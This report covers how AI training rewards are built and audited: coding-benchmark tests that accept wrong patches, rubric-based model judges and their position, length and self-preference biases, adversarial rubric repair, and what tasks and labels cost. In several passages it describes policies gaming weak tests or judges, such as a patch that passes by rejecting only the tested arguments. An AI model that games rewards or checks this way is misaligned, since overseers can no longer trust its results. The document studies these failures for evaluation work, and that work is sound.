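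| Rajan, SWE-bench Verified | 49 | 28.5%, later corrected to 22.4% | Tests accept a wrong patch |
| Rajan, R2E-Gym | 16 | 25% | Tests accept a wrong patch |

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each one. Tests that reject correct patches make a task look hard, so these faults were probably more common among the 138 than among the other 362. If the other tasks were all sound, the 82 or so faulty ones would make up about 16% of the benchmark. The audit is also a poor guide to how often tests accept wrong patches, because tasks with weak tests are easier to pass and so were less likely to be selected. Even so, it shows the limits of human screening, since three experts had reviewed each task when OpenAI assembled the set in 2024.

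An automated filter selected 286 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks for detailed review. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. The engineers more often found that tests covered too little of the requested feature. They chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks in the same depth, so OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the benchmark is broken could leave out some faulty tasks. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified in February but later withdrew the recommendation.

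Dan and colleagues later repaired or removed 480 of the same 731 tasks, or 66%. Many of these changes were minor. For 223 tasks, the only specific change was to grading files, for instance to run just the relevant tests. The 66% figure is therefore compatible with OpenAI's lower figure for broken tasks.

Rajan's audit has changed the most since publication. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites it as finding that 25 to 28.5% of audited tasks accept a wrong solution. Rajan had a model write patches that were meant to be wrong, then ran the tests on them. In SWE-bench Verified, such patches originally passed on 14 of 49 tasks, all from two of the benchmark's 12 repositories. Rajan later found that for three of those tasks the only passing patches were correct fixes, which left 11 tasks, or 22.4%. The R2E-Gym figure rests on at most four of 16 tasks and can't be checked the same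 way because Rajan had not kept the patches.

The rate also depends on how hard someone searches for wrong patches that pass. Using a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Rajan found such patches for 28 of the 49 tasks in one run. The model was given 30 lines of the reference patch, which a policy in training would not have. Without those lines, the rate was 32%. The original audit's rate falls to 16% if only patches that a human reader labelled as cheating are counted.

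SWE-Bench Pro still had weak tests after its 404-hour repair. Rajan sampled 100 of the 642 tasks in the new version and got wrong patches past the tests in 23. One task asks for a security option that rejects untrusted arguments, and a patch passed by rejecting only the two arguments in the tests. Dan and colleagues had mainly repaired instructions and grading files, which makes correct patches less likely to fail. Their engineers wrote almost no new tests, so many wrong patches were likely to still pass.

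### From faulty tasks to wrong rewards

All these audits count tasks, but Youden's index requires the share of wrong attempts that pass. Rajan counts a task as faulty if its tests accept one wrong patch, even if they would reject nearly every wrong patch that a policy actually writes. On another coding benchmark, DeepSWE 1.1, Rajan could get a wrong patch past the tests in 9 of 112 tasks. Yet among 1,344 passing patches from five leading models, Rajan confirmed only 12, or 0.9%, as wrong. This is a minimum because the criteria for calling a patch wrong were strict. Another audit, TestJack, used different models and criteria and rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE attempts, so the real share of passing attempts that are wrong is very uncertain.

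Rajan also tried to infer from benchmark scores whether models benefit from weak tests. In the first version of the audit, 134 models passed the tasks with weak tests 14.1 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. Rajan later found that randomly chosen tasks produced a gap that large 8% of the time. When a stronger attacker was used to identify the tasks with weak tests, the gap was larger, but most of it reflected how easy those tasks were to pass.

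Records of training data give more direct evidence that wrong attempts receive rewards. Rajan found 324 wrong fixes (about 6.5%) among 5,016 recorded attempts from SWE-smith, a public training set. In a sample from Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces collection, 9 of 384 rewarded attempts were wrong. For two of those nine, the tests covered only unrelated changes that the engineers had submitted with the fix, so a patch could receive full reward without fixing the bug. Models made all of these judgements, and Rajan treats both counts as minimums.

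These records show what the tests rewarded, but not what a policy learned from those rewards. To investigate what policies learn, Zhang trains models on weak and strengthened tests.

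## Building rubrics and model judges

A program can check a pivot table, but it can't determine whether medical advice is safe for the person asking or whether a slide deck is persuasive. An answer can be accurate but incomplete, or thorough but hard to follow, so a rubric lists these qualities separately for a model judge to check.

### Turning an opinion into criteria

A consultant may feel that a deck looks amateurish, but a judge can't apply that feeling consistently, so the consultant has to work out what caused it. Perhaps the slide titles name topics instead of stating conclusions, and one chart has no units. Each complaint can then become a yes-or-no criterion, such as "every chart labels its units".

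Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, recommend that a rubric draw on expert knowledge, cover common mistakes as well as merits, and give more weight to what matters most. They also want a judge without specialist knowledge to be able to assess each criterion separately. "Recommends a safe dose" doesn't meet this requirement, because the judge would have to know which doses are safe. One of their medical rubrics instead specifies about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours.

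Other experts can then check the list. For *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), a benchmark of medical consultations, three experts voted separately on each proposed criterion and suggested changes. The builders dropped any criterion with fewer than two votes to keep it, merged those that overlapped and revised the wording. Merging affects the score because two criteria that test the same thing give that thing double weight.

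### Scoring one answer

Positive criteria describe what an answer should contain, and negative criteria describe mistakes. The score is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

score = (weights of positive criteria met + weights of negative criteria avoided) / total weight

Suppose a parent asks whether to give a ten-month-old with a cold some antibiotics left over from her brother's ear infection. The policy answers: "No. Colds come from viruses, and antibiotics don't work on viruses. Give her plenty to drink and a little honey for the cough. She should be better in about a week."

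| Criterion | Weight | Judge's decision | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections | 7 | Met | 7 |
| Advises against using the leftover antibiotics | 5 | Met | 5 |
| Names symptoms that need urgent care | 6 | Not met | 0 |
| Suggests a way to ease the symptoms | 2 | Met | 2 |
| Negative: promises that the baby will recover without treatment | 4 | Avoided | 4 |
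| Total | 24 | | 18 |

The answer scores 18/24, or 0.75. The first criterion and its weight come from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The other criteria and weights are invented.

HealthBench itself uses a slightly different formula, which gives negative points for mistakes and divides the sum by the maximum possible total (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026, *Does the Citation Matter?*). This answer would get 14/20, or 0.70. An empty answer would get 0, whereas the formula above would give it 4/24, or 0.17, for avoiding the mistake. The choice makes no difference to GRPO, because one score is a fixed multiple of the other plus a constant.

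A score can be wrong because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the criteria themselves are flawed. If the judge treated "should be better in about a week" as a promise, the score would fall to 14/24, or 0.58. The criteria also don't mention that honey can cause botulism, a dangerous poisoning, in babies under one. A perfect judge would therefore still give 0.75, and could count the honey as a way to ease the symptoms. To fix this, someone who knows about the risk has to add a criterion.

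### Physicians' rubrics and model-written ones

OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 different criteria (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*). Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. For example, a response that recommends a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one loses 8 points. Physicians wrote most of the criteria to fit a single conversation each, but 34 "consensus" criteria apply to many. In the 3,474 questions that Agnoli and colleagues used, the median rubric had 12 criteria, and about 30% of all criteria described content to avoid.

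Agnoli and colleagues used these rubrics to grade the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results. The summaries earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy but only 21.6% of those for completeness, a difference that a single overall score would not have shown.

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, tested whether rubrics also work as rewards in training. They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions with reference answers, and had OpenAI models write a rubric for each question, averaging 7.5 criteria. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which attempted each question 16 times. GPT-4o mini judged the attempts, and they used GRPO to update the model.

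In one version, the judge assessed each criterion separately and a program applied the formula above. In the other, the judge received the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10. The single score worked better overall. Training on it gave relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, over training on the same judge's scores without a rubric.

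The 31% gain on HealthBench warrants some caution because GPT-4o mini judged both the training attempts and the benchmark results, so the policy may have learned to produce answers that this judge scores highly. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so its smaller gain is more reliable evidence.

In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others:

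| What the judge used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Neither a rubric nor a reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| A model-written rubric, made with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Model-written rubrics matched the physicians' only when the model had a reference answer. Without one, its rubrics did no better than just giving the judge the reference answer. *RubricBench* (2026) also found that judges do worse with rubrics they write themselves than with human-written ones, and that extra computing at test time does not close the gap.

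Models can write flawed rubrics. One of the published science rubrics is for a question about how "immulcifiers", presumably a garbled form of "emulsifiers", affect solubility. The model-written rubric awards points for explaining how immulcifiers work, so an honest answer that questioned the word could lose those points.

When Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels that weighted criteria as essential, important or optional, the score rose from 37.2% to 38.8%. Removing the negative criteria instead left the score at 37.2%. They suggest that models write weak negative criteria because predicting a policy's mistakes takes experience. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so the other criteria helped.

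### One score or many criteria

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, describe formats ranging from one holistic score, through separate scores for a few qualities, to a long list of yes-or-no propositions. The evidence is mixed on whether splitting up a judgement makes it more reliable.

The best result for splitting comes from *PrismaCoder* (2026), in which 20 people and three model judges rated 100 pieces of code and web pages. Agreement between judges and people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.30 to 0.51 with a single score and from 0.86 to 0.92 with a rubric. But the people used the rubric too, so the experiment shows that people and models apply a rubric in much the same way, not that the rubric captures what people would have preferred without it.

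Legal work gives reason to doubt that rubrics always improve grading. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how to grade legal answers, describes a test in which attorneys judged outputs constructed at three levels of quality. Their rankings correlated with the intended order at 0.91 when they compared outputs in pairs, but at 0.15 when they scored them with rubrics.

Other comparisons between judging an answer as a whole and judging it in parts have had mixed results. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) tested whether judges could tell if a reference text supported an answer. On one dataset, four judges were 7 to 16 percentage points more accurate when they assessed the whole answer, but on another, splitting it into claims worked as well or better. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that splitting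 greatly reduced agreement with people on an instruction-following task, and attributed such differences partly to how the separate scores are combined. This is consistent with Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, in which the single rubric-guided score performed better.

Separate criteria still help developers find faults in a judge. In *Autorubric* (2026), a judge correctly identified 70% of cases of brevity but only 14% of cases of verbosity. A developer who knows this can count words instead of relying on the judge to assess length.

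### General or specific, additive or required

Developers can easily reuse general criteria, such as Anthropic's 16 constitutional principles, and have to test them only once. Specific criteria are written for a single prompt and can include the fact or danger that matters in that case. Gunjal and colleagues found that a policy trained with one generic list for every prompt (with criteria such as "response is concise") did worse than those trained with specific rubrics.

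Raters also seem to apply specific criteria more consistently. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) repeated ten simulated consultations with a second patient actor. Rankings from case-specific criteria were moderately to highly consistent between the two actors, but general ratings of qualities such as clear explanation were sometimes unreliable. HealthBench's mix of shared and specific criteria is a sensible compromise, though someone has to write the specific ones for every prompt.

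Developers also choose whether good points can make up for bad ones, as they can under the additive formula. If someone added a negative criterion about honey with a weight of 8, the answer to the parent would still score 18/32, or 0.56. A developer could instead make that criterion required, so that any answer that fails it scores 0. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) uses a gentler version, which combines scores so that the total stays close to the lowest one.

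However, requiring every criterion would give the policy too little information to learn from. If it meets each of five criteria 70% of the time, independently, it meets all five only 17% of the time. In many groups, every attempt would then score 0 and the group would produce no update, whereas additive scoring would still distinguish an answer that meets four criteria from one that meets two. It seems reasonable to require only the few criteria that concern serious harm and add up the rest. Gunjal and colleagues compared the formula with a single overall score but did not test required criteria, so their results don't settle the question.

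### What the judge can see

A judge with a fixed context receives the attempt, the rubric and whatever else the developer supplies. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a judge that gathers evidence before deciding, such as by opening a file, running code or looking up a guideline. The second kind can check whether a policy that reports updating a database did so, or look up a drug dose it doesn't know. The survey compared the two on three benchmarks and found uneven gains for the second kind, but these benchmarks mostly test preferences between answers, where there may be little evidence to gather.

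In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured how much a judge can miss when its context is fixed. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system answered that the passages it had found didn't say. A judge given only the answer found no error in three runs. When it was also given the passages, it found that one of them quoted $100 to $300 per square foot.

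The three judges tested differed in price by a factor of up to 17. Without the source text, their balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of faulty and sound items they classified correctly) was between 0.565 and 0.587. With the source text, it was between 0.775 and 0.795, and Youden's index rose from at most 0.17 to at least 0.55.

Giving a judge more material does not always improve its judgments. A judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source found nearly as many errors as one given the whole text. On news summaries, adding a correct reference summary to the article removed 82% of the precision that the article had provided, probably because many different summaries are acceptable. A reference did help on questions with one right answer. Kumar and colleagues, who work for a company called Hosho, tested 81 predictions. Only 32 met the standard they had set in advance, so their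 measurements are more persuasive than the theory behind them.

### Calibrating a judge against people

To calibrate a judge, a developer has people grade a sample of attempts and compares their decisions with the judge's. At least two people should grade each attempt, because how often they agree with each other shows how often to expect the judge to agree with them.

For HealthBench, 186 physicians made 60,896 decisions about whether particular answers met the consensus criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, report that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. GPT-4.1 did about as well as another physician would. In a sample that Agnoli and colleagues rechecked, it scored 0.707 for agreement with physicians, compared with 0.681 for physicians with each other. (The measure, macro-F1, gives equal importance to "met" and "not met",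 so a judge can't do well by always choosing the more common one.)

That result is reassuring about the consensus criteria, but 85% of the criteria in Agnoli and colleagues' study were specific to one conversation, and the check did not cover them. A judge can also agree with physicians as often as they agree with each other without being right, if the physicians are often unsure.

Clearer tasks with enough context could remove a little of the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Differences in the physicians' leniency accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their decisions. Most of the variation depended on the case, and nothing the researchers measured explained much of it.

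If the judge falls short, the developer can reword criteria, add examples or change the judge, and should then test it on new attempts. This process requires human labels throughout. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes a method that finds the parts of a rubric on which several model judges disagree and clarifies the wording without human labels. The judges then agreed more with each other, but no more with people. Adding judges may not help either. In *DischargeBench* (2026), a benchmark of models that explain hospital discharge instructions, adding two leading models to the original judge did not raise agreement with physicians.

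An average can also hide a failure that matters in training. *SoK* lists a legal benchmark, LexRubric, on which a judge ranked whole models much as experts did (a correlation of 0.80) but agreed with them only moderately on individual criteria (a Cohen's kappa of 0.59). A benchmark may need only the ranking, but GRPO compares attempts by the same policy, so it depends on the individual decisions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a more extreme case in essay grading. Five automatic judges matched the exact human label for cohesion 36 to 45% of the time, close to a human rater's 45%, but matched the label for grammar only 0.4 to 19% of the time, compared with about 50% for the rater.

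A judge's calibration may not last, because training changes the policy's attempts. Two groups of physicians graded the same answers for *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese-language benchmark. Their agreement was poor in only 5 to 7% of cases for three of the models, but in about 28% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. If some models' answers are harder for people to grade, a judge that did well on the policy's early attempts may do worse on later ones.

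### Position, length and familiar style

Judges that compare two answers may favour the first. Scoring each answer separately avoids this position bias, which is also smaller in some judges than it used to be. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured an average position bias of 0.020 for three Anthropic models and 0.004 for Kimi K2.5.

The same work measured bias towards longer answers in 21 judges and found almost none, with every value below 0.011. It warns against generalizing from one rubric and one way of measuring length, and other results from 2026 support this. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five judges preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. When the longer answer was more complete, all five usually chose it. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tests judges of images and text, found that length bias was a bigger problem than position bias.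 Developers therefore have to measure length bias for each judge and task.

Judges also tend to favour answers by themselves or related models. Pombal and colleagues found that this happens even when judges apply yes-or-no criteria that a program could check. They asked models whether pieces of code would pass particular tests. When the code failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass it if it had written the code itself as if an unrelated model had. These errors were still rare, because GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its decisions correct. Most other judges had ratios between 1 and 2.

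On HealthBench, model judges' preference for their own answers shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. The bias was stronger for negative criteria and for subjective topics such as communication. But Llama 4 Maverick graded its own answers more harshly than other models' answers. In a separate test on instruction-following, a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

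If a policy and its judge come from the same family, the judge may give a larger bonus to attempts that sound most like its own writing, and training would then push the policy towards that style. A bonus that applied equally to every attempt would cancel out in GRPO.

### Attacking a rubric before training

Calibration can show whether a judge applies the criteria properly, but it won't reveal a criterion that nobody wrote. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find such gaps before a policy exploits them. Their system, RubricArmor, uses language models in several roles:

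1. A model writes a rubric for the prompt.
2. An attacker writes an answer that is meant to get full marks despite a serious defect, and names the defect.
3. A judge scores the answer with the rubric. If it gets full marks, another model checks that the defect is real and substantially lowers the answer's quality.
4. A repair model changes the rubric to catch the defect.
5. The judge scores the answer again. The system accepts the new rubric only if the answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

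The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change. In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer is Paris, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks until the repair adds a criterion about location.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Averaged over nine sets of pairs, rubrics written directly by a model scored the better answer higher 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. When the attacker described possible defects instead of writing an answer, RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 71.7%, so most of its benefit depended on having a concrete answer to test. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, which suggests that the repairs mostly made existing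 criteria more precise.

The researchers then trained three small policies on rubrics for 2,000 prompts. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, by varying margins. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a judge compares a policy's answers with another model's, RubricArmor raised a 3-billion-parameter policy's win rate, adjusted for length, from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best rival. It raised a stronger 4-billion-parameter policy from 40.0% to 42.4%, just ahead of a rival at 42.2%.

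The same model attacks the rubrics, confirms their defects and repairs them, so a danger it fails to detect, such as giving honey to babies, could survive every round. The rules for accepting a repair also don't require scoring an expert-approved answer with the repaired rubric, as a programmer would run new tests on a reference patch. Even with that check, the attacker would get at most seven tries at each rubric, far fewer than a policy will make in training.

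## What evaluators cost compared with labels

If each label costs c, labelling N attempts costs cN. An evaluator costs more at the start because the developer pays F to build it. The developer then pays v for each attempt it scores and M for each revision, so scoring N attempts with R revisions costs F + vN + MR.

The evaluator breaks even when the two totals are equal, cN = F + vN + MR. Solving for N gives the break-even number of judgements:

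N = (F + MR) / (c − v)

If v is at least as large as c, the evaluator saves nothing on each judgement, so the developer never recovers the cost of building it. A developer may also stop using a task before the break-even point, for instance because the policy now solves it every time.

Frequent revisions can have the same effect as a high running cost. If the evaluator needs a revision after every K judgements, revisions add M/K to the cost of each judgement. The evaluator can then pay off only if v + M/K is less than c.

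Labels can also be part of F. OpenAI needed rankings for 33,207 prompts to train InstructGPT's reward model, and anyone who calibrates a model judge needs people to grade a sample. In these cases, the choice is between labelling every attempt and labelling enough to build an evaluator.

### Working through a $1,000 task

Experts who train AI models earn up to $100 an hour, according to an early 2026 Business Insider report that the Ukrainian financial site Мінфін relayed in *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026). A laboratory pays more if it hires them through a company such as Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and programmers to produce training data. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. At that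 ratio, an expert who earns $100 an hour costs the laboratory about $150 an hour, and a five-minute label costs about $12.50.

Suppose a task with its evaluator costs $1,000 and a laboratory uses it in five training runs, with 64 attempts in each. The evaluator makes 320 judgements, at about $3.13 each before running costs. Expert labels for the same attempts would cost $4,000, or $12.50 each. The evaluator breaks even after 80 judgements, early in the second run. An expert would have to judge each attempt in 75 seconds to match the evaluator's price over all five runs.

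Cheaper labels or a more expensive judge can change this result a lot. The next table also includes a 50-cent label, which is one minute's work from someone who costs the laboratory $30 an hour. The running costs are illustrative and assume model output costs $15 per million tokens.

| Evaluator, costing $1,000 to build | Running cost per judgement | Break-even against a $12.50 label | Break-even against a $0.50 label |
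|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Close to $0 | 80 | 2,000 |
| Model judge that writes 2,000 tokens on each of 12 criteria | $0.36 | 83 | 7,143 |
| Model judge that writes 500,000 tokens while gathering evidence | $7.50 | 200 | None |

Suppose the tests accept wrong attempts, and rebuilding them costs another $1,000. If the developer finds the fault before training, the cost rises to $6.25 per judgement. If the developer finds it only after the third run, the first 192 scores are unreliable and the new tests score only the remaining 128 attempts. Each reliable judgement has then cost $15.63, more than the expert's label. The laboratory has also used computing time on three runs with a faulty reward.

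Revising an evaluator is often much cheaper than rebuilding it. The engineers in Dan and colleagues' study spent 404 hours revising the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, or about 33 minutes per task. At $150 an hour, that would cost $83 per task, which adds about 26 cents to the cost of each judgement when spread over 320 judgements. But the revisions left many weak tests in place.

Labelling is also slow. At five minutes per label, labelling R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would have taken about 440,000 hours and cost about $66 million. Each of the 10,400 updates would have had to wait for 43 hours of labelling, though many people could have shared the work.

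A developer cannot rerun a group of experts as easily as a test suite. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of expert-graded business decisions, lists this as a limitation. Grading newer models gets harder as the original experts become unavailable, and a new group would give different grades, which would have to be reconciled with the old ones.

### What laboratories pay

Barber and Denain collected most of the public prices for tasks and environments in early 2026. The price for simple website copies comes from *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), which the research firm SemiAnalysis published in January.

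| Purchase | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, and rarely $20,000 for complex software engineering | Barber and Denain, several interviewees |
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | Up to about $300,000 | Barber and Denain, one interviewee |
| Supply contract | $300,000 to $500,000 in some cases, and often $1 million or more per quarter | Barber and Denain, two interviewees |

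A copy of an application can support hundreds of tasks, so its cost per task depends on how many the developer can write for it. A $300,000 copy with 300 tasks adds $1,000 to each, which doubles the cost of the $1,000 task to $2,000, or $6.25 per judgement. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI has bought hundreds of the simpler website copies. Laboratories buy such copies once and reuse them for later models. Coding environments more often hold a single task, but they are fairly cheap to set up.

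Vendors can also divide F among several buyers. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. ChinaTalk notes that reselling a finished product costs almost nothing, so that premium makes sense if exclusivity means giving up several other sales. Micro1 has a gross margin of 80 to 90% on data it sells to more than one customer, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Inc. Russia. Its competitor Mercor had a gross margin of 33% across its whole business in the second quarter of 2026.

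In March 2026, hackers claimed to have stolen Mercor's data, which was allegedly on sale for $1 million. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* points out that Mercor was paying contractors more than $1.5 million a day, so copying the data could cost far less than building it. Outsiders did not know, however, how much of the stolen material was training data.

For programming, developers can make F very small by collecting tasks automatically. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, whose pipeline started with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub. A language model wrote the installation instructions for each candidate, and a program ran the tests before and after the engineers' fix. The pipeline kept 21,336 tasks, or about 5%. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub. At $1,000 each, those tasks would have cost about $25 million. But tests collected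 this way can still reject correct patches, as many in SWE-Gym do, so developers may have to spend some of the savings on checking and revising them.

### The size of the market

Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% from a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from companies that develop foundation models, 茄子 reports. If two-thirds of its revenue went to contractors, Mercor paid them about $2.3 million a day. In November, it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026).

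These figures don't show how much laboratories spend on evaluators, because companies like Mercor sell labels, worked solutions, rubrics and environments together. The mix seems to be changing, as Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds environments, in July 2026 (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). Sales to China are similarly hard to break down. Industry sources cited in Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu* say the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, but ChinaTalk says environments make up only part of what such companies sell there.

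The only large figure specifically for environments is for planned spending. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* by Epoch AI's Josh You. At that rate, $1 billion would be about 2.5% of a year's computing bill. The comparison is loose, because the two figures are a year apart and the computing bill probably includes serving customers. Still, it suggests that environments cost a laboratory far less than computing.

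### How much compute one task uses

How much to spend on a task depends partly on how much compute a bad one would waste. In August 2025, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu estimated in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that a laboratory would soon spend $2,400 of compute on each task. They assumed 64 attempts in each of five runs, with each attempt using 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, or $7.50. They concluded that laboratories would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task, because it makes little sense to save money on a task when training on it costs so much more.

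Erdil and his co-authors work for Mechanize, which sells such tasks, and their essay ends by advertising for engineers to build them. They therefore have a commercial interest in the conclusion, though they give every number needed to check it.

A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives a much lower estimate of $10 to $1,000 in compute for a hard programming task, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. Mechanize's 320 attempts fall within the post's range for attempts, so the two estimates differ mainly in the cost per attempt.

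The estimates differ partly because they are based on different attempt lengths. Erdil and colleagues wrote that attempts at leading laboratories' tasks averaged around 100,000 tokens at the time, and projected a fivefold increase, to 500,000, over the next year. The lower estimate was based on an expectation that attempts would be shorter on average, because laboratories also train on many small tasks.

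They also price the tokens differently. The $15 is what xAI charged customers for output from its Grok 4 model. Mechanize treats this as the true cost because a laboratory that uses its chips for training can't sell that computing time. The other author replied that customer prices can easily be three times what the computing costs. Mechanize's approach is right if a laboratory has more customers than it can serve, but it overstates the cost of using chips that would otherwise be idle.

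The number of attempts is less certain than Mechanize's essay suggests, too. It attributes the group size of 64 to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek's R1-Zero run used 16 attempts per question. Changing these assumptions has a large effect:

| Assumptions | Compute per task |
|---|---|
| Mechanize's original estimate | $2,400 |
| Computing costs a third of the customer price | $800 |
| 16 attempts per run | $600 |
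| 100,000 tokens per attempt | $480 |
| 100,000 tokens, at a third of the customer price | $160 |
| All three changes | $40 |

A commenter on the Redwood post argued that its estimate was too low by a factor of 10 to 100, because a run might have 100 steps with about 100 attempts each. The commenter seems to be counting the attempts in a whole run, which would normally cover many tasks. R1-Zero made only about 26 attempts per question.

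Each estimate may be reasonable for some tasks. Some long programming tasks already take millions of tokens per attempt, which would make even $7.50 too low, while a short task could cost a few cents. Mechanize's essay looked somewhat high as a forecast of typical prices about halfway through the year it covered, when Barber and Denain's interviewees gave a range of $200 to $2,000.

The estimate matters when a developer decides how carefully to build a task. Suppose another $500 of work would make the task less likely to be useless. If a useless task would waste $2,400 of compute, the work pays for itself by lowering that risk by 21 percentage points. If it would waste only $160, the saved compute can't cover the $500, and the developer would need another reason to do the work, such as preventing the harm that a bad reward could do to the policy.

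### How many labels an audit needs

A developer also needs labels to find out how often the evaluator is wrong. To estimate an error rate p to within a margin d at 95% confidence, the usual approximation for the sample size is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Estimating a false positive rate of about 2% to within one percentage point takes n = 3.84 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01² ≈ 750 attempts. All 750 have to be wrong attempts, because only a wrong attempt can be a false positive. The evaluator would accept about 15 of them. Halving the margin to half a point would take four times as many attempts, or about 3,000.

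An audit of the same precision gets more expensive as the policy improves, because the developer doesn't know in advance which attempts are wrong and needs a larger sample to find enough of them. If 60% of the policy's attempts are wrong, finding 750 wrong ones takes about 1,250 expert labels and costs nearly $16,000. If only 10% are wrong, it takes about 7,500 labels and costs about $94,000.

Youden's index also depends on the share of correct attempts that the evaluator accepts. If that share is around 90%, measuring it to within three points takes about 380 correct attempts, and the same labelling would usually provide that many.

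A developer can audit attempts from many tasks together, since a $16,000 audit is too expensive for a single $1,000 task and 320 attempts can't include 750 wrong ones. Spread over 1,000 tasks, the audit costs $16 per task, but it measures only the average error rate and can't identify most of the faulty evaluators. The number of tasks sampled also matters. If 75 tasks supply ten wrong attempts each, and each evaluator accepts either all ten or none, the 750 attempts are only as informative as 75 independent ones.

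A cheaper audit can set an upper limit on the evaluator's false positive rate without measuring it precisely. If the evaluator rejects all of 150 independently chosen wrong attempts, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 2%. Builders can also avoid paying for labels by making wrong attempts deliberately, as Rajan did. This finds faults in the evaluator but doesn't estimate how often the policy's own mistakes get through, because the policy may make different ones.

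Training changes the policy's attempts, so the developer has to repeat any of these audits from time to time, which adds to the evaluator's cost.

### Why a judge can't replace most of the labels

A model judge might make audits cheaper. To estimate a policy's true success rate, a developer could have the judge score thousands of attempts, label a small random sample of them, and use the labels to correct the judge's bias. If the judge accepts 80% of all attempts, but its acceptance rate on the labelled sample is five percentage points above the true success rate there, the corrected estimate is 75%.

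Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's scores with true labels can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half, even with unlimited scores from the judge.

The theorem assumes that the true score and the judge's score are each either 1 or 0, and that the developer wants to know the model's average true score. It also assumes that the labelled attempts are independent random draws and that the method is unbiased, meaning its estimates are right on average. A slightly weaker version covers judges that give scores between 0 and 1.

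The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's scores and the true ones. With unlimited scores from the judge and the best possible correction, each true label is worth 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used without the judge. There is no saving if ρ is zero, and each label is worth more than two only if ρ² exceeds one half.

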